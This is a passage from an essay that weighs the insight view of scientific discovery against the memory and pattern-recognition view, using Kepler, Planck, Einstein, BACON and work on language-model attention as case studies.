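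Skill at chess transfers poorly to other subjects, as you'd expect if a master mostly knows a lot of chess positions. If masters won by being generally good at forming concepts, they ought to do well at most other things. But people can cope with subjects in which they have very little experience, and knowing 50,000 chess positions doesn't help someone choose a mortgage. The memory view can explain intelligence in general only if some of the patterns people learn are abstract enough to apply across subjects.

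### Prediction and association

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld computer company Palm and then turned to neuroscience, proposed in *On Intelligence* (2004) that intelligence is mainly memory and pattern recognition. He described the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a memory that constantly predicts what will happen next. If somebody moves your doorknob an inch while you're out, you'll notice as soon as you reach for it, because your brain has predicted where it would be.

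In Hawkins's memory-prediction framework, the lower regions of the cortex store short sequences of sights, sounds and touches. When a region recognises a sequence, it sends a name for the sequence up to a higher region, which stores sequences of names and sends predictions back down. Higher regions leave out details that vary, so a person can recognise a song in a new key and predict its next note. Hawkins thought creativity was the same process at a more abstract level, predicting something unfamiliar by analogy with something familiar.

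One of Hawkins's arguments was that neurons are too slow to compute the answer when we recognise something, so the brain must retrieve it from memory. In the half second it takes to recognise a cat in a photograph, a signal can pass through a chain of only about a hundred neurons, which he thought was far too few steps. But AlexNet, a neural network that made a breakthrough in recognising images in 2012, has only eight layers of learned connections. A short chain can compute a great deal if enough connections work at the same time in each step. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins put more weight on how the cortex builds models of objects, which brings him closer to Lake and colleagues.

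Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar position from the study of language models. In a 2024 conversation recorded by Patel, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, he suggested that "most intelligence is pattern matching", and that a hierarchy of associative memories could do a lot of it. An associative memory finds things by their content rather than by an address. Language models contain an operation of this kind called attention. Each stored item *i* has a key *k* and some content *v*, and the model compares the keys with a query *q*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of each item is

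weight of item i = exp(q · kᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(q · kⱼ) over all items j

The product q · k measures how well a key matches the query, and the output is an average of the contents in which better matches get more weight. If two items have match scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88 per cent of the weight and the second gets 12 per cent.

Bricken pointed out that such a memory can clean up a poor input, as when you recognise a friend's face through rain. It can also return something different from the query, so that A leads to B and B leads to C. Higher levels can then associate the associations. A wedding ring is a metal band, but it also brings to mind marriage and everything that goes with it. Bricken was also struck that an associative memory designed by Pentti Kanerva in the 1980s closely resembles both attention and the circuitry of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.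 He said fruit flies have similar circuitry.

The resemblance is interesting, but if flies have the circuit too, it can't explain why people do physics and flies don't. The difference must come from how much the memories hold and how they are layered. Patel asked about Sherlock Holmes, who links clues by deduction rather than association. Bricken answered that Holmes uses higher-level associations and would also need a very long working memory to keep returning to the clues as his theory developed. That is plausible, but it makes reasoning a process in which each step uses the results of the last, and a big store of associations wouldn't be enough without that process.

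### Analogy and habits of mind

In a 2001 essay, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that analogy is the core of thought and that people build concepts by making one analogy after another. A small child first uses the word "mother" for one person, then extends it to other children's mothers and to animals, and can eventually understand "motherland". If he is right, forming a concept and noticing a likeness are the same activity, and people on the two sides of this debate disagree over a distinction that doesn't exist.

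Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to show how this could work. It solves puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to?" The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after *z*. An elegant answer is *wyz*, which treats *xyz* as a mirror image of *abc* and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward. Copycat had no similar puzzle in memory, but it sometimes found this answer by swapping "first" for "last" and "next" for "previous" when it got stuck.

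Copycat's success is good evidence that a process of finding similarities can change how it represents a problem, which is most of what psychologists mean by restructuring. But Hofstadter and Mitchell had given the program all the concepts it needed.

Howard Margolis, who taught public policy at the University of Chicago, made the broadest claim, arguing in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) that all thinking is pattern recognition. In his account, cues in a situation call up a pattern, that pattern cues the next, and people mostly work out their reasons afterwards.

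One of Margolis's cases was Copernicus, who argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. Astronomers had had nearly everything they needed to reach this conclusion for 1,400 years. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, every planet has a motion synchronized with the Sun's, which strongly suggests that the observer is moving. In a later book, *Paradigms and Barriers* (1993), Margolis blamed the delay on a habit of mind. Astronomers pictured the planets in tightly nested shells, which left no room for orbits around the Sun. On his account, escaping this old pattern mattered more to Copernicus's discovery than any special power to invent a new one.

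Copernicus also had precedents. He knew that some ancient Greeks had thought the Earth moved, and he quoted Virgil's line about sailors who see the land recede as they leave harbour. But every astronomer who had been to sea had seen the same effect, so it can't by itself explain why Copernicus applied it to the planets and the others didn't.

### Is logic remembered too?

Logical reasoning looks like the hardest case for the memory view, because whether an argument is valid does not depend on its subject. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the software Mathematica, suspected that memory accounts for logical reasoning too. He noted that people find remarkable connections in memory almost instantly but reason logically only by laborious steps. He suggested that at each step they recall a pattern of argument they learned from experience.

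Wolfram only suspected this, but psychologists had already found relevant evidence. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually about one person in ten gets this right.

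In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a puzzle with the same logic. The cards stood for people in a bar, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. About three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person. If people reasoned by applying the same rule of logic to every problem, the subject matter shouldn't have made such a difference.

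People can reason well about a case they haven't met before. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) tested students on a rule that sealed envelopes needed a more expensive stamp. Students in Hong Kong knew such a rule and did well, while students in Michigan didn't know it and did worse. When the researchers explained the reason for the rule, the Michigan students did about as well as the others. They couldn't have been relying on memories of such envelopes, so they seem to have understood that this was a case of needing permission, which is a fairly abstract idea.

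### Any two things are alike

All these theories depend on likeness, which leads to a serious problem. Peirce remarked that any two things resemble each other equally, and the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a mathematical version of this, called the ugly duckling theorem, in the 1960s.

Suppose there are two swans and a duckling, and each way of picking out none, some or all of them counts as a property. That gives eight properties. The two swans share exactly two of these, the one that picks out just the swans and the one that picks out all three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share exactly two. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ properties, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. So no pair is more alike than any other unless some properties count for more than others.

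Evolution can supply some of these weights and experience others. Training does this for a language model by adjusting the keys and queries until useful memories get high scores. But no amount of practice at comparing planets will give any weight to the observer's motion until someone asks whether the observer is moving.

### When does a pattern become a concept?

The memory view can explain almost anything if "pattern" is defined broadly enough. In *Rethinking Intelligence*, the computer scientist Egil Diau argues that language, planning, abstraction and insight are all pattern matching. He says people go wrong by relying on superficial likeness and succeed by finding structural likeness, and he counts both as evidence for his theory. It is hard to think of a result that he would have to count against it.

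Simon's productions raise the same difficulty. He pointed out that programmers can build a general-purpose language entirely out of productions, and Wolfram says much the same about the rules at the core of Mathematica. Such a language can express any program. So if following a production is pattern recognition, all computation is pattern recognition, including whatever Deutsch thinks happens in a creative mind. On that definition the memory view is true, but it no longer conflicts with the insight view.

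The memory view makes a definite claim only if "recognition" means relying on similarity to stored cases. It then predicts that people will do worse as problems become less like those they know. The results with random chessboards fit this prediction, and those with Wason's cards largely do. The results with Cheng and Holyoak's envelopes are harder to classify, because the students found the answer once they saw the right abstract similarity.

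Pattern matching at that level may be hard to distinguish from having a concept. In chess, for example, a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. A beginner may recognise only the forks she has already seen, while a better player can spot a fork by any piece, set one up several moves ahead, and find one in a chess variant with pieces she has never used. If a pattern matcher could do all that, it would be hard to say what part of the concept it lacked.

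So the two sides largely agree about how people use concepts, but they still disagree about where a concept comes from when nobody has taught it. Chunking explains how a player learns patterns from thousands of games, but a scientist facing a new problem may have only a few examples. To show that recognition was enough, a defender of the memory view has to identify the stored case the scientist used and explain why that case came to mind rather than another.

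## Did Kepler and Planck find patterns or invent concepts?

In 1609 the astronomer Johannes Kepler announced that Mars goes round the Sun in an ellipse, a kind of flattened circle. In 1900 the physicist Max Planck presented the formula that led to quantum theory. Supporters of the insight view and the memory view both cite these discoveries as evidence. They are good test cases because Kepler wrote down his failures as well as his successes, and historians have traced Planck's work almost week by week.

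### The quarrel over Kepler's ellipse

The Cambridge philosopher William Whewell thought that Kepler connected scattered observations of Mars by adding a conception from his own mind, the ellipse. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer who made the observations, had the same facts but never thought of an ellipse.

John Stuart Mill disagreed with Whewell in *A System of Logic* (1843), which began a long debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes. Mill thought the ellipse was in the facts and Kepler merely described it. He compared Kepler to a sailor who follows a coast back to where he started and concludes that the land is an island. Mill thought Kepler went beyond description only when he assumed that Mars would keep following the same path. Whewell replied that this assumption was already part of the discovery. *Whewell on Kepler on the Orbit of Mars*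 explains that Whewell thought the word "orbit" implied a continuous path that the planet repeats.

Mill's comparison doesn't quite work, because nobody can see the orbit of Mars the way a sailor can see a coast. From the Earth, Mars seems to drift across the stars and sometimes reverse direction. But Whewell's case has a weakness too, because Kepler didn't invent the concept of an ellipse. Greek mathematicians had studied ellipses in detail by about 200 BC. If Kepler had a conceptual insight, it was to use an ellipse to represent a planet's path.

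In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the American philosopher N. R. Hanson went further than Whewell and argued that even seeing depends on concepts. He imagined Kepler and Tycho on a hill at dawn. Tycho, who believed the Sun circles a stationary Earth, sees the Sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a fixed Sun. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but Hanson thought they see different things in an important sense.

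A defender of the memory view can accept all of this. Chase and Simon's chess master also saw more on the board than the beginner did, and he had learned to do so from thousands of games. Kepler's university teacher, Michael Mästlin, had taught him to think of the Earth as moving. Kepler could use Tycho's records only because the two agreed about measurements despite their different concepts.

### A program that finds Kepler's third law

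Whewell himself divided the search for a law into three steps, which *William Whewell's "Discoverer's Induction" (Part 3)* (2019) lists as selecting the independent variable, constructing the formula and determining the coefficients. In the 1970s Pat Langley, who worked with Herbert Simon, wrote a program called BACON that could construct formulas from data. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

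- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises while the other falls, multiply them.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, show how such rules lead to Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619. The law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to orbit once. The table follows the same steps using the distances Kepler had in 1618, as listed in Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery*. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance, and periods in years.

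| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.388 | 0.2408 | 1.61 | 0.63 | 1.007 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.6152 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.003 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.001 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.07 | 0.991 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet to within about one per cent. None of these steps requires a concept of a planet. With a few more rules, the program also rediscovered Ohm's law for electric circuits and the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.

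BACON could even introduce quantities that nobody had measured. In an example from Simon and colleagues, a stretched spring joins two blocks, and the program receives the ratio of their accelerations on release. With block A on one end, the ratios for blocks B, C, D and E are 1.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.8. The program stores each number as a property of its block. When B replaces A, the ratios for C, D and E are 0.667, 1.33 and 1.5, each 0.833 times the number already stored for that block. So a single number for each block, its mass, is enough to predict the ratio for any pair.

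This is awkward for the strong insight view, since mass appears nowhere in the measurements. But the programmers had written the rule that gives each object a number when the results depend on which object it is, and nothing in the program connected that number with how hard a block is to lift. In a similar case, BACON worked out from chemical data that a unit of oxygen weighs sixteen times as much as a unit of hydrogen. Simon and colleagues denied that BACON had an atomic theory, but admitted that it was hard to specify what was missing.

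People can find Kepler's third law from bare numbers too. Qin and Simon (1989), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the distances and periods without saying what the numbers were, and recorded their attempts to find a law. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. They mostly searched through possible formulas, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

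Kepler took much longer. According to Heeffer, Kepler thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after miscalculating, and came back to it on 15 May, after what he called seventeen years of labour on Tycho's observations. But Qin and Simon had told people which numbers to compare and had told them to look for a law. Kepler was looking for God's plan of the solar system, and he had also tried to find it in musical intervals and in five nested regular solids.

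### Who chooses the variables?

Critics of BACON object that its programmers had already done the hard part. They gave it the two quantities that mattered, and left out the planets' colours and brightness and everything else that Kepler might have considered. They also supplied very clean numbers. The first version of the program received three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which its authors admitted they had contrived to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that another formula fits these three planets equally well:

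P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

He suspects that BACON found Kepler's law rather than the rival formula because the programmers had set up its rules to find that law. But the rival formula isn't a serious alternative, because a curve of that type can go through any three points, and for the real Mercury the formula gives a year of about minus eight days.

Heeffer's example from optics is more damaging. In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy published a table of how far light bends when it enters water. As the incoming ray's angle increases in steps of ten degrees, the angle in the water goes 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35 and so on, with each increase half a degree smaller than the one before. A pattern-finding program could find this rule, which fits the table perfectly. But the rule doesn't correctly describe how light bends, and it probably comes from a method ancient astronomers used to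 construct tables.

Kepler worked from a medieval version of the table. He saw that the steps were too regular and concluded that its author, Witelo, had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly. To work that out, Kepler had to think about how people make tables as well as about the numbers.

A pattern can also be accurate for a long time and still be a coincidence. In the eighteenth century astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, roughly follow the formula 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The formula worked for Uranus, and the dwarf planet Ceres filled a gap at k = 8. But it puts Neptune at 38.8, and Neptune is at about 30. Kepler's third law held up, and Isaac Newton explained it by gravity. Good predictions don't show that someone has found the underlying law, and the same problem arises with an AI model trained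 on planetary orbits.

Simon answered the objection about variables by arguing that people search for those as well. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argued that scientists search among possible problems, representations and instruments by the same general methods that chess players use to choose a move. He gave an example from his own work. In many books the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Simon found a formula for such data and vaguely remembered seeing something like it in a book of integrals. He looked through the book and found the function he needed. Then he imagined an author adding one word at a time, which gave him a mechanism that could produce the pattern.

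Simon was right that choosing variables can be a search. Someone who has measured ten things about each planet has only 45 pairs to compare, and a computer could try them all in an instant. But BACON didn't choose its variables this way, and comparing every pair doesn't help if the quantity that matters isn't on the list, as was the case for the orbit of Mars.

### Why the ellipse took years

Tycho's records gave the direction of Mars as seen from a moving Earth, but not its distance. Kepler worked out the distance by comparing observations made 687 days apart, the time Mars takes to go round the Sun. Mars was then back in the same place but the Earth wasn't, so the two lines of sight crossed at Mars. The most useful data for finding the ellipse therefore didn't exist until Kepler had calculated them, and he could do that only because he believed that the Earth moves.

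Kepler also thought that a physical force from the Sun drives the planets round and weakens with distance, so he looked for a path that such a force could produce. Earlier astronomers had mostly looked for combinations of circles that would reproduce the planets' positions. Kepler's idea led him to measure distances from the Sun itself, whereas Copernicus had measured them from the centre of the Earth's orbit, and to ask how a planet's speed depends on its distance from the Sun.

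Kepler started working on the orbit of Mars in 1600. His best model with a circular orbit disagreed with some of Tycho's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the full Moon's width. He trusted Tycho and gave up the circle. For a while he believed in an egg-shaped orbit and used an ellipse only to make the calculations easier.

Kepler had found that the orbit was narrower than a circle by 429 parts in 100,000. He then happened to notice nearly the same digits in a trigonometric value connected with Mars, 1.00429, and wrote that it was like waking from sleep. This is what Simon meant by recognition: Kepler saw a familiar number and recalled something he already knew. It gave him the correct rule for Mars's distance from the Sun at each point in its orbit. But he made a mistake in working out the orbit's shape from that rule, and for a time he thought the rule excluded an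 ellipse. When he realised that the rule and the ellipse were compatible, he wrote, in a passage that Whewell quotes, "What an absurdity on my part!"

Kepler's work on Mars was not much like sailing round an island, which is what Mill compared it to. Peirce thought Mill was wrong to say that Kepler had only described the facts, and considered the work the greatest example of abduction in history.

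Recognition clearly helped Kepler, but the number 429 meant something to him only because he was already asking about the distance between Mars and the Sun. Asking what the Sun does to a planet was a new way of representing the problem, so the ellipse supports at least the weak insight view. It doesn't show that Kepler made the idea from nothing, since he compared the Sun's force to the light of a lamp and to magnetism, which the English physician William Gilbert had written about in 1600. Much of Kepler's physics was also wrong, because planets don't need a push to keep moving.

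### Planck fits a curve

Planck's work began with the question of how much energy the light inside a hot oven, which physicists call black-body radiation, has at each frequency. Gustav Kirchhoff had argued that the answer depends only on the oven's temperature, whatever the walls are made of, so Planck thought the answer must be fundamental. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula that agreed with the measurements of the time. By 1899 Planck thought he had derived it from the second law of thermodynamics, the principle that the entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system never decreases.

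According to *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory* (Klein, 1961), two experimenters in Berlin, Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum, measured infrared light with very long wavelengths in the autumn of 1900 and found that Wien's formula failed badly there. At those wavelengths the energy was proportional to the temperature. They told Planck a few days before presenting their results at a meeting on 19 October, and he came to the meeting with a new formula.

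To find it, Planck went back to a quantity from his earlier theory, the second derivative of an oscillator's entropy with respect to its energy *u*. Wien's formula was correct if −1 divided by this quantity was proportional to *u*. The new measurements required it to be proportional to *u*² at long wavelengths. So Planck tried the simplest expression that included both, a multiple of *u* plus a multiple of *u*². With *f* for frequency, *T* for temperature and *A* and *B* for constants, the old and new formulas are:

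Wien: energy = A f³ ÷ e^(Bf/T)

Planck: energy = A f³ ÷ (e^(Bf/T) − 1)

Planck's formula and Wien's differ only by the "− 1". When Bf/T is 10, e^(Bf/T) is about 22,026, so subtracting one makes almost no difference. When Bf/T is 0.1, e^(Bf/T) is about 1.105, so subtracting one leaves 0.105, and Planck's formula gives more than ten times as much energy as Wien's. Rubens checked Planck's formula against his measurements that night and told him the next morning that it fitted everywhere. Rubens and Kurlbaum then compared five formulas. Only one of the others fitted equally well, and it was more complicated, with an exponent of 1.3 chosen to match the data.

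Up to this point, the memory view explains Planck's discovery well. He had new data and two formulas that each worked in part of the range, and he combined them in the simplest way. Planck said that, until he could explain it, the formula was only "a law disclosed by a lucky intuition". But his luck owed a good deal to his three years of work on the theory. He knew from that work which quantity to adjust, and nobody could have identified that quantity from the measurements.

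### Where the energy elements came from

Over the next two months Planck looked for a reason why his formula should be true. He turned to Ludwig Boltzmann, whose statistical approach he had long distrusted. Boltzmann had connected the entropy of a system with the number of ways, W, in which its parts can be arranged:

S = k log W

To use this, Planck needed to count the ways in which a number of oscillators can share a fixed amount of energy. If they can divide the energy as finely as they like, there are infinitely many ways. So he divided it into P equal "energy elements" for N oscillators to share, and used the formula

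W = (N + P − 1)! ÷ [(N − 1)! P!]

For example, two oscillators can share three elements in 4! ÷ (1! × 3!) = 4 ways. The first can have three, two, one or none, and the second gets the rest. To recover his October formula, Planck had to make the size of each element proportional to the oscillator's frequency *f*, so that it equalled *hf*, where *h* is a constant. From the measurements he calculated *h* to within about one per cent of its modern value. He presented this derivation on 14 December 1900.

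Even the energy elements had a precedent. In an 1877 paper that Planck cited, Boltzmann had divided the energy of a gas into equal elements to make the counting possible. The same paper contained the formula for W. Klein reports the historian Léon Rosenfeld's suggestion that Planck worked backwards from the entropy his October formula required, calculated what W would have to be, and recognised the result as very close to Boltzmann's expression. Klein thinks Planck's 1943 account confirms this. Nauenberg (2016) adds that Planck could have found part of the October formula in Boltzmann's paper.

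If Rosenfeld is right, the step that made Planck famous was largely recognition. But where Boltzmann ended his calculation by shrinking the energy elements to zero, which made energy continuous again, Planck kept them at a fixed size. Quantum theory depends on that difference, but Planck didn't understand what he was doing, so it isn't a clear example of conceptual insight.

Planck probably didn't realise in 1900 that his idea was revolutionary. Helge Kragh, a historian of science, reviews the evidence in *Max Planck* (Physics World, 2000). In a letter of 1931, Planck called the energy elements "a purely formal assumption" to which he hadn't given much thought. Another historian, Thomas Kuhn, argued that Planck didn't introduce the quantum in 1900. In his papers of 1900 and 1901, Planck never clearly says that a single oscillator can have only the energies 0, *hf*, 2*hf* and so on, and in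 his lectures of 1906 he treats its energy as continuous. Kragh thinks there is evidence on both sides. Klein gives Planck more credit than Kuhn does, but agrees that people don't always recognise a revolutionary idea, even their own.

Other physicists had to work out what Planck's formula meant. In 1905 the British physicist James Jeans objected that Planck should have let the energy elements shrink to zero, and that the true value of *h* was zero. That same year, Albert Einstein saw that the formula implied something new about light. Planck accepted that classical physics couldn't explain *h* only in about 1908, partly under the influence of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz.

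### The catastrophe that Planck wasn't answering

Many textbooks tell a more dramatic story, in which physicists already knew that classical physics predicted infinite energy at high frequencies, the "ultraviolet catastrophe", and Planck invented the quantum to get rid of it. The story suits the insight view well because in it a new concept resolves an impasse.

Historians reject the textbook story. Klein found no sign that physicists in 1900 were aware of any such crisis. Lord Rayleigh had published a two-page note that June with the classical formula, but he added a factor that kept the energy finite at high frequencies. Klein thinks Planck probably saw the note and paid it little attention. Rubens and Kurlbaum treated Rayleigh's formula as just another attempt to fit the data, and it didn't fit. According to Kragh, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest coined the name "ultraviolet catastrophe"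 only in 1911. Kragh calls the textbook story "closer to a fairytale than to historical truth", and *The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2024) describes it as one of the most common myths in the history of quantum physics.

Balani and Panda (2026) still rely on this story in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, where they use Planck to argue that language models can't make this kind of discovery. They say that the infinite energy forced him to think of the quantum, and that he couldn't have got there by finding patterns because "there was no dataset to compress". But Rubens and Kurlbaum had given him one, and he compressed it into a formula with two constants.

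Balani and Panda have a stronger case when they treat the quantum as more than a summary of the data, though Planck's work after 1900 supports this better than the ultraviolet catastrophe does. Planck had the measurements, the formula and an accurate value for *h*, but he still spent years trying to fit them into classical physics, so finding the pattern evidently didn't give him the concept.

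## How did Einstein arrive at relativity?

Supporters of the insight view cite Albert Einstein more than they cite anyone else. Kepler had Tycho's records and Planck had new measurements, but Einstein seems to have changed physics twice with hardly any new data. His special theory of relativity (1905) rejected the idea of a single "now" for the whole universe. His general theory (1915) replaced the force of gravity with a curvature of space and time.

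### The problem he was trying to solve

The principle of relativity states that if you're in a closed cabin moving steadily in a straight line, you can't measure your speed with any experiment inside it. Galileo knew this was true of ordinary moving objects, but by 1900 light looked like an exception. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism gave light a fixed speed, *c*, of about 300,000 kilometres per second. Physicists took this to be its speed relative to the ether, a substance they thought filled all space. If so, people on a moving Earth should be able to detect their motion by measuring the speed of light in different directions.

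John Norton, a historian of science, describes in his online course *Einstein for Everyone* how a puzzle about magnets persuaded Einstein that light was no exception. Moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet, but Maxwell's theory explained the two cases differently. A moving magnet creates an electric field, which pushes the charges in the wire. A magnet at rest creates no electric field, so when the wire moves instead, a magnetic force pushes the charges because they are moving. Einstein found it "unbearable" that these should be two different cases. He concluded that whether there is an electric field depends on how the person measuring it is moving.

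Einstein then spent years trying to change Maxwell's theory to fit the principle of relativity. He tried an emission theory, in which light leaves a lamp at speed *c* relative to the lamp, much as a ball thrown from a train also has the speed of the train. But he couldn't make this agree with everything else physicists knew about electricity. It seemed that light always travels at *c*, however fast the lamp is moving, and that the principle of relativity is also true, but he couldn't see how both could be right.

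According to a listener's notes on a lecture in Kyoto in 1922, Einstein said he had spent almost a year thinking about the problem without success before he took it to his friend Michele Besso. He suddenly saw the answer while they were talking, and he finished the theory five weeks later. Psychologists define insight by this pattern of impasse and sudden solution, but the account is a translation of notes on what Einstein remembered 17 years after the event.

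### What Einstein changed about time

Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving train. For a passenger, the light reaches both ends of the train at the same moment, because it has equally far to go. For someone on the platform, the back of the train is moving towards the light and the front is moving away from it. If light travels at *c* for that person too, it reaches the back first. So the two people disagree about whether two events happened at the same time, and neither is wrong. For a 300-metre train travelling at 180 kilometres an hour, they disagree by only about a sixth of a trillionth of a second, which helps explain why nobody had noticed.

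Once Einstein accepted this, he could keep the principle of relativity, the fixed speed of light and all of Maxwell's equations.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz already had much of the mathematics. In 1895 he had used a quantity he called "local time" to simplify the equations for objects moving through the ether at speed *v*. At a distance *x* along the direction of motion, it was

local time = t − vx/c²

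For the train's speed and length, vx/c² is the same sixth of a trillionth of a second. Lorentz treated local time as a mathematical device, but in 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained that moving observers would get local time if they set their clocks by exchanging light signals. In 1904 he described relativity as a general principle of physics. He still distinguished the apparent time of moving clocks from the true time of clocks at rest in the ether.

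Einstein dropped the distinction between local time and true time. In 1907 he wrote that one needed only to realise that Lorentz's local time "can simply be defined as 'time'". Norton thinks this remark is autobiographical (*How Einstein Did Not Discover*, 2016).

Einstein credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach with helping him to give up the idea that distant events are simultaneous for everybody. They held that a concept is justified only so far as experience supports it, and he realised that no experience supports this one. Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, argues that they gave him this general account of concepts rather than any particular doctrine about time. So even his willingness to give up an old concept came partly from his reading.

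### Two popular stories

Norton says that special relativity was not Einstein's direct response to an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, although many textbooks present it that way. In 1887 they compared the speed of light in different directions, hoping to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and found no difference. Norton adds that this result may even have been unhelpful to Einstein. An emission theory also predicts it, so it couldn't show him that his emission theory was wrong.

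In the other story, the 16-year-old Einstein imagines chasing a beam of light and realises he would see a frozen wave, which is impossible. It makes relativity look like the product of one childlike question. But Einstein didn't write the story down until 1946, after the psychologist Max Wertheimer had questioned him for hours about how he made his discoveries. The thought experiment also doesn't work as an objection to the ether, since anyone who keeps pace with a wave should see it standing still, as a surfer does. Norton suspects Einstein mixed a teenage memory with his objections, years later, to the emission theory.

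Einstein's own accounts also made him look more solitary than he was. Giacomini (2026), in *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902*, notes that the 1905 paper contains no references and that Einstein's popular book on relativity never mentions Poincaré. Yet in December 1901 Einstein had written that he wanted to study what Lorentz had published on the electrodynamics of moving bodies, the subject of the 1905 paper. He later said he had developed his early work on heat without knowing Ludwig Boltzmann's earlier research, although his letters show he had read Boltzmann closely.

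Supporters of the insight view often quote Einstein, who wrote in 1933 of the fundamental laws of physics that "there is no logical path to these laws; only intuition" can reach them. He may have been right, but his testimony is weaker evidence because he had a habit of leaving out the books and colleagues that helped him. However, none of the predecessors he left out had said that local time was simply time.

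### "The happiest thought of my life"

In 1907 the editor of a physics journal asked Einstein for a review of relativity, so he had to consider gravity. In Newton's theory the Sun's pull reaches the Earth instantly, which makes sense only if there is a single "now" for both. Norton explains that other physicists, including Poincaré, thought Newton's theory was easy to repair. They could suppose that gravity takes about eight minutes to arrive, as sunlight does, and there were many ways to change the theory to allow this.

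Einstein noticed that in the repaired theories, a ball thrown sideways would fall slightly more slowly than one dropped straight down. Other physicists knew about this and ignored it, because the difference was far too small to measure. Einstein wouldn't accept it, because it contradicted Galileo's finding that all bodies fall alike.

Newton's theory gives every object two kinds of mass. Inertial mass measures how hard the object is to accelerate, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. With *g* for the strength of gravity, a falling object's acceleration is

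acceleration = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × g

All bodies fall at the same rate only if gravitational mass and inertial mass are always equal. Gravity may pull on a cannonball with a thousand times the force it exerts on a marble, but the cannonball is also a thousand times as hard to accelerate. Newton's theory does not explain why the two masses are equal.

Einstein said the happiest thought of his life was that someone falling off a roof doesn't feel their own weight. He then considered the reverse case, in which a physicist stands in a closed box, far from any planet, while something pulls the box upwards faster and faster. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, as if they had fallen together. Einstein's equivalence principle states that the physicist really is in a gravitational field. All bodies must fall alike in such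 a field, so the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is no longer a coincidence.

From here Einstein could deduce consequences. A beam of light sent across the box will hit the far wall slightly lower than where it started, because the box speeds up while the light is crossing. So gravity must bend light. He also showed that a clock near the floor runs slower than one near the ceiling, and calculated that gravity should stretch the wavelength of sunlight by one part in two million.

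### Curved space and a wrong turning

Einstein found another clue in a spinning disk. In special relativity, a moving ruler is shorter in the direction of its motion. If a disk ten feet across is standing still, it takes ten one-foot rulers to cross it and about 31 to go round the edge. If it spins with its edge moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the rulers along the edge shrink and those across the middle don't, so it takes about 39 to go round. The circumference is no longer π times the diameter, so the geometry taught at school doesn't apply. Since Einstein had already connected acceleration with gravity, he suspected that gravity affects geometry as well.

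By the summer of 1912 Einstein needed mathematics he didn't know, so he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Grossmann found a 1901 review article on it in the library. The article built on the work of Bernhard Riemann, who had shown in the 1850s how to measure the curvature of a space from inside it.

Curvature can replace a force. If two people set off due north from different points on the equator, they get closer together and meet at the North Pole, though nothing pulls them towards each other. In general relativity, falling objects likewise follow the straightest paths available, and these paths come together because matter has curved space and time.

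Einstein had precedents for this idea. In 1908 his former teacher Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a four-dimensional "spacetime", though Norton says that Einstein was still reluctant to use it in 1912. Einstein's private notebook from around that time contains a proof, in ordinary mechanics, that a particle that moves freely over a curved surface but can't leave it follows the shortest line along that surface. If you replace the surface with spacetime, you have something very close to the central idea of general relativity.

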